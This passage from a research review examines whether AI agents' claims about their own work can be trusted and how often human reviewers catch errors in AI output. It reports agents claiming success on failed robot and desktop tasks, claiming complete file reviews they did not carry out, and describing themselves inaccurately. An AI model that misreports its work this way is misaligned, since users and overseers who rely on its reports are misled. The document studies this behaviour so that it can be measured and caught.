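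More recent models show the same problem when they operate robots. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated robot arms through the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. Claude ended 82.1% of its failed episodes by claiming success, and GPT ended 70.9% of its failed episodes that way. Given only the last camera images that the agent had already received, a fresh model identified 70% of Claude's false claims and 81% of GPT's as failures. The agents had made most of those claims without looking at the scene again.

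The results from these three papers are easier to compare when claim precision stands next to the success rate:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Claim precision | Failures that ended in a claim of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design agents, single attempt | 64% | 64% | 98% |
| Design agents, must measure before claiming | 78% | 96% | 14% |
| Desktop agent, Qwen3.7-plus | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| Desktop agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 31% | 45% | 48% |
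| Robot agent, Claude Opus 5.5 | 70% | 74% | 82% |
| Robot agent, GPT-6 Astra | 72% | 78% | 71% |

An agent that always claims success has a claim precision equal to its success rate. The Qwen desktop agent solves 80% of tasks and has a claim precision of 81%, so its claims add almost no information beyond its success rate. UI-TARS has the lowest precision in the table, but its claims are more informative relative to its ability because it often doesn't claim success. Only the design agents that had to measure first made claims that a user could mostly rely on.

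The rate also varies widely between models. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents that announce completion falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures on a set of personal-app tasks, with individual models ranging from 13% to 89%. The rates were higher on easier tasks, because agents claimed success after very little exploration.

### Claims about the checking itself

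An agent can also misreport how much it has checked. In these experiments, this is the closest equivalent to a chatbot ending its answer by saying it has checked all references. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service. Every collection was small enough for the model to read in full. The researchers compared each report with the log of what the agent had opened. They used a lenient standard, in which a single line unique to a file was enough for the file to count as covered.

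Agents left at least one file out of their review in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, they explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% they did not mention the gap. They had instructions to describe how they scoped the review, but disclosed the gap in only about one in five incomplete runs.

The researchers had planted errors in the files to see whether a reviewer would find them. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these errors at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. A user can't tell from the report whether an agent opened every file, but can check this in a log of opened files.

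Agents that check their work still let many errors through. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) followed ten agents on command-line tasks. They identified the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the computer's state at that moment, and ran the official tests on it to compare the results with those of the agent's own checks.

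The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of runs. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. But the checks missed 39% of the wrong solutions, and only 52% of the solutions that passed were right. Although the checks passed 90% of correct solutions, these rates imply that only about three in ten first solutions were correct, so nearly as many wrong solutions passed as correct ones.

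The agents repaired about half of the errors they detected, and accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. A self-check can improve the work considerably and still be weak evidence that the result is right, because an agent often writes its own tests. If it has misread the task, the tests may contain the same misreading.

### Self-description and behaviour

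Some researchers ask models about their general habits instead of a particular piece of work. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) had 25 models answer 300 questionnaire items, 30 times each. The items covered behaviour such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. The answers were very consistent and fell into five groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

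Contreras also collected 2,500 of the models' answers to ordinary requests. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300 for the same five qualities, and three LLM judges rated all of them. The correlation between self-reports and human ratings averaged *r* = .09, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Humans and LLM judges agreed much better, at *r* = .51, so the human ratings were not random.

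Human raters were more consistent about guardedness than about any other quality, but their ratings correlated at −.14 with the models' self-reports. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Self-reports and human ratings matched most closely on verbosity (*r* = .40), although with only 25 models even that could be chance. Models that described themselves as wordy did not clearly write longer answers (*r* = .12).

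Models' self-reports of responsiveness correlated much more strongly with LLM judges' ratings (*r* = .53) than with people's ratings (*r* = .18). A developer who used only LLM judges to validate a model's self-description might therefore conclude that it was accurate. This difference comes from one of several comparisons, and the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the finding needs to be replicated.

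The study shows that a model can describe itself consistently but inaccurately. It measured style and habits, not factual accuracy, and its human raters gave only their impressions, so it can't show whether a model is more likely to be right about a reference when it is confident.

### What self-reports can still do

A model's scores can be much too high and still rank tasks usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Removing flawed and already solved problems left 87. The model's forecasts averaged 62%, which would mean about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by forecasting 50% every time.

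The model was better at ranking the problems than at estimating its chances of solving them. The AUROC was 0.71, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance of success, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only a few problems would have done well to start with those the model rated highest. Nine successes are limited evidence for this, especially since some of them shared a method of proof.

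Asking models about their confidence may also be less useful than asking about effort or ability. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models answer questions from 38 kinds of task and then rate their confidence, the effort the task took, their ability and four other qualities from 1 to 10. Across most models, effort or ability predicted success better than confidence did. Models tended to report more effort when their answers were wrong. The best single rating for each model beat confidence by roughly 7 to 10 points of AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100). Choosing the best rating after seeing the results inflates that figure somewhat, but effort also came out ahead when the researchers measured how much each rating added to confidence as a predictor.

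Effort ratings worked best for tasks that need several steps of reasoning. Confidence and ability ratings were more often the best predictors for recalling facts. An invented reference such as Halvorsen and Pritchard is a failure of recall, so asking about effort might not have exposed it.

Reflecting on effort before answering also helped some models decline questions they would have got wrong. On hard tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right 28% of the time when it had to answer everything, 32% when it could decline, and 39% when it first considered the effort involved. Gemini 3.0 Flash improved only from 52.4% to 53.0% between the first and last conditions. Its effort ratings before answering were informative, but it rarely declined.

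Developers can also train a model to rate its own work more accurately. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to state at every step of a task how likely it was to succeed in the end. The training reward included the term 1 − (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is the outcome. This term turns the Brier penalty into a reward, and its average is highest when the model states its true chance of success. If that chance is 30%, the term averages 0.79 when the model states 30% and 0.43 when it states 90%.

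On recorded runs from two text-based games and a simulated web shop, training raised AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. When the model trained on its own live attempts in one of the games, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it solved no fewer tasks.

Long runs tend to fail, which explains part of that improvement. In both games, a formula using only the step number and output length predicted success better than the trained model's confidence did. After Hathidara controlled for those two factors, the trained model's AUROC was still between 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained model's was roughly at chance. In live tests, the trained model was good at identifying from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but much worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task.

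Luo and colleagues trained models to check and repair their work rather than to score it. A small model produced a solution, a stronger model checked and repaired it, and the small model was then trained on the successful repairs. After this training, the share of the command-line tasks solved rose by 10 to 17 percentage points for three small models. Both kinds of training depended on automatic judgments of each outcome. For medical advice or legal research, a developer would first need experts to make those judgments.

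## How often do reviewers catch errors known to be in the text?

Reviewers usually catch fewer than half of the errors known to be in a text. In three tests from 2025 and 2026, trainee doctors, practising doctors and people with teaching experience missed between 56% and 74% of them. Two of the three research teams also counted how often reviewers objected to something that was right. The miss rate is hard to interpret without that count.

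### Hits, misses and false alarms

Imagine a reviewer who flags 60% of the wrong answers she reads. She sounds fairly useful, but if she also flags 60% of the right ones, her verdicts give no clue to which answers are wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists took over from radar engineering, separates a reviewer's ability to tell wrong items from right ones from her general readiness to object. With "the item is wrong" as the signal, every verdict is one of four kinds:

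| | Item is wrong | Item is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags it | Hit | False alarm |
| Reviewer passes it | Miss | Correct rejection |

The colleague who gave the lithium answer 5 out of 5, invented study included, committed a miss.

The hit rate *H* is the share of wrong items that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of right items that she flags. The theory assumes that each item arouses some degree of suspicion, that wrong items arouse more of it on average, and that she flags anything above a personal threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong items, two numbers describe her:

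d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves. At 0, the reviewer can't tell wrong answers from right ones. At 1, a reviewer with no bias gets about 69% of her verdicts right, and at 2, about 84%. Response bias, c, is the position of her threshold. A positive c means she is reluctant to flag answers, and a negative c means she flags them readily. The reviewer who flags 60% of wrong answers and 60% of right ones has a d′ of 0. Another who flags 60% of wrong answers but only 10% of right ones has a d′ of 1.53.

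Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, warns that "sensitivity" can cause confusion because psychologists use it to mean d′, while doctors use it to mean only the hit rate.

### Trainees who accepted most of what they read

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating AI into clinical education*, gave GPT-4o 386 questions from a practice version of a Chinese exam for general practitioners. It answered 312 correctly. Senior doctors read the explanations and found that 13 of the correct answers had faulty ones. The researchers then showed a selection of the output, half of it wrong, to 137 trainees in general practice at four hospitals. The trainees marked each item as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The researchers ran the test in group sessions to stop trainees from looking anything up, so the trainees' verdicts are impressions in the sense used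 so far.

The median trainee accepted 86% of the right items and 74% of the wrong ones. The hit rate was therefore 26% and the false-alarm rate 14%:

d′ = z(0.26) − z(0.14) = −0.64 + 1.08 = 0.44

c = −½ × (−0.64 − 1.08) = +0.86

Zhou and colleagues report a mean d′ of 0.39, slightly lower than the value above because they averaged each trainee's d′, while the calculation above starts from medians. By either figure, the trainees could barely tell wrong from right, and they strongly preferred to accept.

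The paper treats a correct answer as the signal, so its "hit rate" of 86% is the share of right answers that trainees accepted, not the share of errors they caught. Its "false alarm rate" of 74% is the share of wrong answers they accepted. Treating wrong answers as the signal instead would leave d′ unchanged and reverse the sign of c. The 44.2% in the abstract is GPT-4o's own accuracy on the exam's clinical cases, not a detection rate.

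Even the 26% may overstate how many wrong answers the trainees caught. The paper doesn't explain how it counted "uncertain", and if that counted as not accepting an answer, trainees rejected fewer than 26% of the wrong ones outright. The researchers also excluded five questionnaires "with all correct answers". If those came from trainees who had marked everything as correct, the remaining trainees were slightly better at catching errors than the full group.

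Telling trainees to be more suspicious would not help much if their d′ stayed the same. With a neutral threshold, they would catch 59% of the wrong items but also reject 41% of the right ones, and the share of correct verdicts would rise only from 56% to 59%. To do much better, they would have needed more knowledge or permission to look things up.

GPT-4o got 19% of the exam questions wrong. If the trainees had reviewed all its answers and performed as they did in the test, the share of wrong answers would have fallen only slightly, to 17% of those they passed.

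One odd result in the paper shows why the share of correct verdicts is a poor summary. The trainees' accuracy was lowest on the questions that demanded the most clinical judgement, yet their d′ was higher there than on simple recall. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the way the two measures combine hits and false alarms, but by their own definitions the measures would always rise and fall together on an even mix of correct and wrong answers. A likelier reason is that the mix was uneven. GPT-4o answered only 30% of the hardest questions correctly, so a selection from them would be mostly wrong answers. Anyone who accepts most of what they read will have low accuracy on such a selection, however well they can tell right answers from wrong ones.

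Medical students did slightly better on an older model's answers. Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, showed 148 final-year students at Imperial College London ten multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5's answers, five of them wrong. The students took the test during a revision lecture about eight weeks before final exams. On the median question, 61% of them correctly judged whether GPT-3.5 was right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and 56% could also give an accurate reason.

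The 61% combines students' judgments of right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show how many of the wrong ones they caught. They might have judged 61% of each kind correctly. If they instead accepted 86% of the right answers, as Zhou and colleagues' trainees did, they would have caught only about 36% of the wrong ones. Waldock and colleagues later treat the 56% as the share of students who knew enough to judge such answers, but it is a median over ten questions and doesn't show how many students were good at the task and how many were guessing.

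### Experts who already had an opinion

Reviewers did better when they had first done the work themselves. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) presents an LLM judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with degrees and teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the judge's score and reasoning for each quality of each video, 120 scores in all, and rated how much they agreed from 1 to 5.

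The researchers had changed 34 of the 120 scores by at least two points. They later dropped eight of these because the right score was unclear or because recognising the error required knowledge from outside the video. The experts were told to verify rather than copy, but did not know that errors had been planted.

An agreement rating of 1 or 2 counted as a catch. By that measure, the experts caught 44% of the 26 remaining errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the 80 scores that were about right. They were much better than the trainees at telling wrong scores from right ones (d′ = 1.13) and nearly as reluctant to object (c = +0.72).

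Experts caught larger errors more often, finding 29% when the planted score was two points off, 41% when it was three and 55% when it was four. A four-point error on this scale turns the best score into the worst or the reverse, so it is surprising that experts missed 45% of them. They also caught undeserved praise (51%) more often than undeserved criticism (40%).

The experts had two advantages over the trainees besides any difference in expertise. They had already scored each video, so they could compare the judge's score with their own, and the researchers had kept only errors that someone could recognise from the video. A real mistake in one of the videos suggests that experts may miss errors that take outside knowledge to recognise. The narrator of a lesson on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, says that DNA is copied in the first prophase, but it is copied earlier,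 in interphase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation when they scored the video alone, while the LLM judge flagged it. Recognising an invented reference also takes outside knowledge, so experts would probably notice one less often than the 44% suggests.

One researcher set the correct scores after seeing the judge's comments, which could have biased the result. But Dong and colleagues repeated the analysis with four other definitions of the correct score, based on the experts' first ratings, and the experts' ability to tell planted errors from sound scores hardly changed.

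After seeing the judge's scores, experts revised only 21% of their own ratings where the judge's score was a planted error and 17% where it was about right. Dong and colleagues present this as a gap between recognising a problem and acting on it, but an expert who thinks the judge is wrong has no reason to change her own score. Revising towards the planted error could have done harm, but experts did this in only about 11 of 312 ratings, or 17% of their revisions in those cases. They failed to flag most of the errors, but few got into the result because the experts had already given their own scores.

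### Errors in messages to patients

Reviewers often have no such safeguard, because their job is to approve or edit an AI-written draft. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement with 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area. The physicians read 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edited each reply until they were willing to "send" it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describe the study.

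Four of the replies had serious errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors (65%), and the average doctor missed two-thirds of them. Only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors, depending on the error, sent the faulty reply unedited. At least four doctors per reply must therefore have edited something else and left the error in. A hospital that judged how carefully its doctors reviewed replies by counting edits would have wrongly classed these doctors as careful.

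The missed blood clot and the missed ketoacidosis were mainly failures of omission. General advice about stomach viruses can be sound, but it was dangerous for this child. To notice the danger, a doctor had to read the parent's message and reach her own diagnosis before judging the reply, and five of the 20 did. Researchers required the experts who scored the teaching videos to form their own view first, but these doctors did not have to.

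The miss rate of two-thirds is a rough estimate because the study had only 20 doctors and four errors. The doctors knew that no patient would receive the messages, which may have made them less careful, though the researchers' presence may have made them more careful. None of the four errors was an invented study or reference. A doctor could in principle have recognised all four from the patient's message and her own medical knowledge, so the study shows how much reviewers can miss even when they have the information they need.

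### Errors that reading cannot reveal

Reviewers cannot detect some errors without a source, and an experiment with an AI reviewer isolates this problem better than the tests with people do. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written briefs on the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. The companies had filed these figures after the model's training data ended, so it could not know them from memory. Its only tool showed a single line of one company's official statement. The researchers varied how many times the model could use the tool and gave it 25 defective briefs at each limit.

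| Look-ups allowed | Defective briefs caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

Reading the text gave the model some idea of where to check. With one look-up, it picked the faulty line 32% of the time, compared with 15% if it had chosen at random. But reading alone was never enough to establish which line was wrong. The experiment involved one model and a task with exact answers, and the paper states that it provides no direct evidence about people. A human reviewer might remember some of the facts, but with an invented reference she is in much the same position as the model with no look-ups.

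### When errors are rare

Half the items were wrong in the tests with trainees and students, 28% of the judge's scores were planted errors, and 22% of the doctors' drafts were faulty. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old models, and a reviewer of a newer system may read dozens of sound answers between two bad ones. She is probably more likely to miss the bad ones as a result. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

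Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed the effect in 2005 with volunteers who looked for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed a far larger share of the tools when only 2% of the pictures contained one than when 50% did, and they also raised fewer false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose four-fold when targets appeared in 1% of trials instead of 50%.

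Experts can also miss what they are looking for. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases had cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but that difference could be chance.

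The published rates are enough to calculate d′ and c for the radiologists, with cancer as the signal, and to set them beside the two tests of AI output:

| Reviewers | Share of items with the signal | Caught | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee doctors, exam answers | 50% | 26% | 14% | 0.44 | +0.86 |
| Experts, scores for teaching videos | 28% | 44% | 10% | 1.13 | +0.72 |
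| Radiologists, laboratory | 50% | 88% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |
| Radiologists, clinic | about 1% | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | +0.16 |

The radiologists' threshold moved by 0.44 towards passing a case between the laboratory and the clinic, and their d′ also appears to have fallen. This fits Wolfe's account of his later experiments, in which a threshold shift was an important part of the prevalence effect but not all of it. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, likewise describes both a more cautious threshold and a search that ends sooner.

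Evans and colleagues could not change the share of cancers without also changing the setting, because researchers cannot control how many of a clinic's real patients have cancer. The radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in an experiment, which may have made them look harder. Still, at least some of the missed cancers were plainly visible. Seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

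Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many of the misses to haste, because people get used to answering "nothing there" and do so before they have thought, a mistake they can correct if given the chance. Haste does not seem to be the whole explanation, since Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite an experiment in which a forced delay before each response did not eliminate the tendency to miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention.

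All these experiments used images, in which the difficulty is finding the target, such as a tumour on a mammogram. A reviewer reading an AI answer can see an invented reference easily, but it looks like any other. If the rarity of errors affects these reviewers, it may do so mainly by changing what they choose to look up. A pharmacist who has searched for 50 references and found every one has less reason to search for the next. Biro and colleagues similarly suggested that a run of mostly sound drafts had dulled their doctors' attention, but they could not test this because they used one fixed mix of drafts.

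Suppose that Zhou and colleagues' trainees moved from a test with half the answers wrong to a job where errors were rare, and that their threshold shifted as much as the radiologists' did. With the same d′, they would catch about 14% of the errors instead of 26%, and their false alarm rate would fall from 14% to about 6%.

Such a shift can be a sensible response to how often a reviewer's objections prove right. In the test, 65% of the items that the median trainee did not accept were wrong. If only one answer in 20 were wrong and her hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, that share would fall to 9%, and most people in her position would learn to object less. Organisers can counter this by mixing known errors into the material, although Becker and colleagues found that this helps mainly when the known errors resemble the real ones.

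### Does a confident reviewer catch more?

Biro and colleagues' survey suggests that organisations cannot treat a reviewer's confidence as a sign that few errors were missed. PcMED Project reports that 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use, but only one had corrected every error. At least 14 of the 15 who thought the drafts were safe had therefore just approved an unsafe one.

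The doctors were rating the drafts, though, not their own skill at checking them. The percentages also can't show whether the most trusting doctors missed the most, because trust and missed errors were both nearly universal.

Zhou and colleagues asked the trainees how well they understood AI, but the paper reports the result inconsistently. The abstract links stricter judgement to better self-rated understanding, while the results section links it to *less* familiarity. Either way, the analysis concerned response bias, not d′, and a strict trainee may simply reject more of everything. Frequent users of AI were also stricter, but they made up only about 8% of the trainees, so that finding depends on very few people.

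The experts in the video test gave the most useful evidence because they expressed degrees of doubt. Their average agreement was 2.73 with planted errors and 3.85 with sound scores, and their ratings separated the two with an AUROC of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Someone with the trainees' d′ of 0.44 would have an AUROC of about 0.62. Experts who did not object outright often still agreed slightly less with a wrong score than with a right one, a difference that a yes-or-no question about errors would not record. With graded answers, the organisers could send everything below a 4 for verification, which would catch more errors but also lead to more unnecessary checks.

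But a reviewer's doubt does little to catch errors if it doesn't affect the verdict. All 12 experts who scored the meiosis video accepted its explanation, including one who admitted in a comment to not knowing enough to judge the point about DNA.

People's beliefs about how they spot errors may help explain misplaced confidence. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 computer engineering students how they recognise false AI output. In 54% of the 96 usable comments, students described judging the answer directly, for example by noticing that it seemed illogical, too general or unrelated to the question. The other 46% described some kind of verification, but three in ten of these involved going back to the same model to repeat the question or ask how confident it was. Only about a third of all comments mentioned checking another source, such as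 a textbook, or running the code.

These are students' descriptions of their habits, and nobody tested how many errors they caught. Someone who watches for illogical answers will remember the obvious errors she caught but will rarely find out about the plausible ones she accepted. Her confidence can therefore grow with experience even if her miss rate stays the same.

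## Does better presentation raise the rating when the content is no better?

Better presentation usually raises the rating. People trust AI answers more when they are longer or sound more certain, even when the extra length or certainty doesn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Both are examples of polish, meaning features of presentation that can change while accuracy stays the same. The evidence that polish raises ratings is good for length and confident wording, mixed for attached explanations and thin for layout.

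### The gap between trust and accuracy

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how far people misjudge AI answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions, and each model explained its answers. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the questions and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with each model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. Participants did not see the models' confidence.

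| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, participants' estimates | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| AUROC, model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC, participants' estimates | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |

For GPT-3.5, participants' estimates were off by an average of 26 percentage points, mostly because they were too high. The model's internal confidence was off by 10 points. Participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

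The gap may be wider because Steyvers and colleagues included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a large sample of trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment. A participant who expected 85% would have been right about the model in general but 22 points too confident in the experiment. This does not explain the low AUROC, which stays the same if everyone's estimates are too high by the same amount.

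### Length

In a second experiment, 179 other participants read explanations of three lengths. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for the short ones. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. The longer the explanation, the more participants trusted it. But their AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, so the extra text raised their trust without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

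In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) compared the effects of length and factual errors. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of its answers to 40 general questions and edited them where necessary. The standard version was correct and about 100 words long. Others were half as long, contained grammatical mistakes, or included about three major factual errors. Judges saw two versions at a time and chose the better one or declared a tie. The judges were 377 crowd workers (people paid for small online tasks), 20 people the paper calls experts, and the models GPT-4 and Claude-1.

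Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If one version's rating is *D* points higher than another's, its expected score against it is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as a half. The crowd workers' ratings for the standard and half-length versions were 1091 and 970. That lead of 121 points gives the standard version an expected score of 67%. The same calculation for the other judges and flaws gives the standard version these expected scores:

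| Opponent | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, half as long | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 61% | 58% | 98% | 92% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |

Crowd workers marked answers down less for major errors than for being short, even though one of the erroneous answers recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. If a long answer with major errors were compared with a short correct one, the long answer would have an expected score of 58% with crowd workers and 31% with the experts.

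Preferring the longer answer can be reasonable, since 100 correct words usually contain more information than 50, but it is harder to justify when the longer answer is wrong. The crowd workers' preferences were all weak, and they agreed with the experts barely more often than chance, so they may also have paid little attention to anything. The experts qualified by holding a master's degree from an English-speaking country, not by knowing the topics, and they judged only 200 pairs.

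Longer answers do not always get higher ratings. The doctors who rated summaries for Shemtob and colleagues disliked superfluous detail. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), ratings rose with length only until answers became repetitive. Models do not always favour length either. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) tested which passages models prefer when answering questions, using only passages that contained the true answer. GPT preferred the longer passage 52% of the time on one set of questions and 40% on another, while LLaMA preferred it 43.5% and 55.5% of the time. A model looking for one fact needs little of the surrounding text, whereas the judges in *Style Over Substance* had instructions to consider the level of detail.

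### Fluency and layout

Grammatical mistakes lower an answer's rating even when every fact in it is correct. In Wu and Aji's experiment, experts penalized grammatical mistakes lightly and factual errors heavily, while GPT-4 penalized both about equally. GPT-4 and Claude-1 are old models, so current LLM judges may weigh grammar and facts differently.

Wu and Aji found that scoring accuracy, helpfulness and language separately made GPT-4 much better at penalising factual errors, but crowd workers did not improve significantly. Scoring accuracy separately doesn't help if the rater hasn't checked the facts.

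Much of what is known about layout comes from statistical adjustment. In August 2024 the operators of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users vote between two anonymous chatbots' answers, introduced "style control". The usual ranking gives each model a strength, chosen so that differences in strength predict the votes. Style control adds terms for how the two answers differ in length, headings, bold text and lists:

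log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + Σ γ × (style of A − style of B)

The sum runs over the style features, each with its own weight γ. A positive weight for length means that voters tend to choose the longer answer even when the two models are equally strong. Length had a far larger weight than headings, bold text or lists. GPT-4o mini and some other small models with long, heavily formatted answers fell in the adjusted ranking.

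This adjustment can remove too much or too little. If stronger models write longer answers because they have more to say, style control removes some credit they deserve. It also doesn't check facts, so a fluent answer with fabricated content still gets credit whenever voters prefer it to a plainer correct answer of the same length and layout. A cleaner test would show people the same words with and without headings and lists. In medicine, even the effect of different kinds of explanation is uncertain, according to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*.

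### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues varied how confident the answers sounded by adding hidden instructions to the prompt. In one, they told the model to be cautious, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and in another, to be authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers then marked which answers contained factual errors. Since the instructions could also change how many errors the models made, the three researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. They left out answers where the model had refused the request.

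| Instruction to the model | Marked as factually wrong by crowd workers | Marked as factually wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in about twice as many assertive answers as cautious ones, but the crowd workers marked errors in less than a third as many assertive answers as cautious ones. Even if every answer they marked was wrong, the crowd workers missed about nine in ten of the faulty assertive answers.

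The researchers' percentages are uncertain. They found faults in 6 of 48 cautious answers and 14 of 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be chance. They also knew what they were testing, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter, so those answers had fewer facts to get wrong. Still, the low percentage from the crowd for assertive answers is hard to explain unless the tone influenced the crowd, because nothing suggests that those answers were more accurate.

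The crowd workers had instructions to check facts with Google or Wikipedia. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median pay worked out at over £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how certain the explanations sounded. Participants trusted explanations most when they began "I am sure", less when they began "I am somewhat sure", and least when they began "I am not sure". Some of the unsure explanations gave reasons for doubt, and one ended by naming a different answer, so participants weren't reacting only to tone.

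A general warning seems to work less well than doubt about a particular answer, since it appears with every answer and can't show which one to doubt. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the disclaimer on medical students in a randomised trial and found it ineffective.

Khaleej Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* describes a test in which 20 language models accepted medical errors more often in realistic hospital discharge notes than in social media conversations. An LLM judge could therefore have the same bias toward professional-sounding text as a human reviewer.

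### An attached explanation

An explanation can give a reader something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested this on 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical training. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group saw no explanation, another saw correct AI-generated ones, and the third saw plausible but misleading ones of similar length and format. A news report on the trial, Solan (2026), in *Study*, gives these results:

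| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Mean confidence (1 to 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of wrong answers that were the option promoted by the misleading explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |

With the most persuasive explanations, 82% of the misled students chose the promoted option, compared with 18% of students who saw no explanation. With the less persuasive ones, 42% chose it, compared with 23%. Confidence rose by about half a point whether the explanation was right or wrong.

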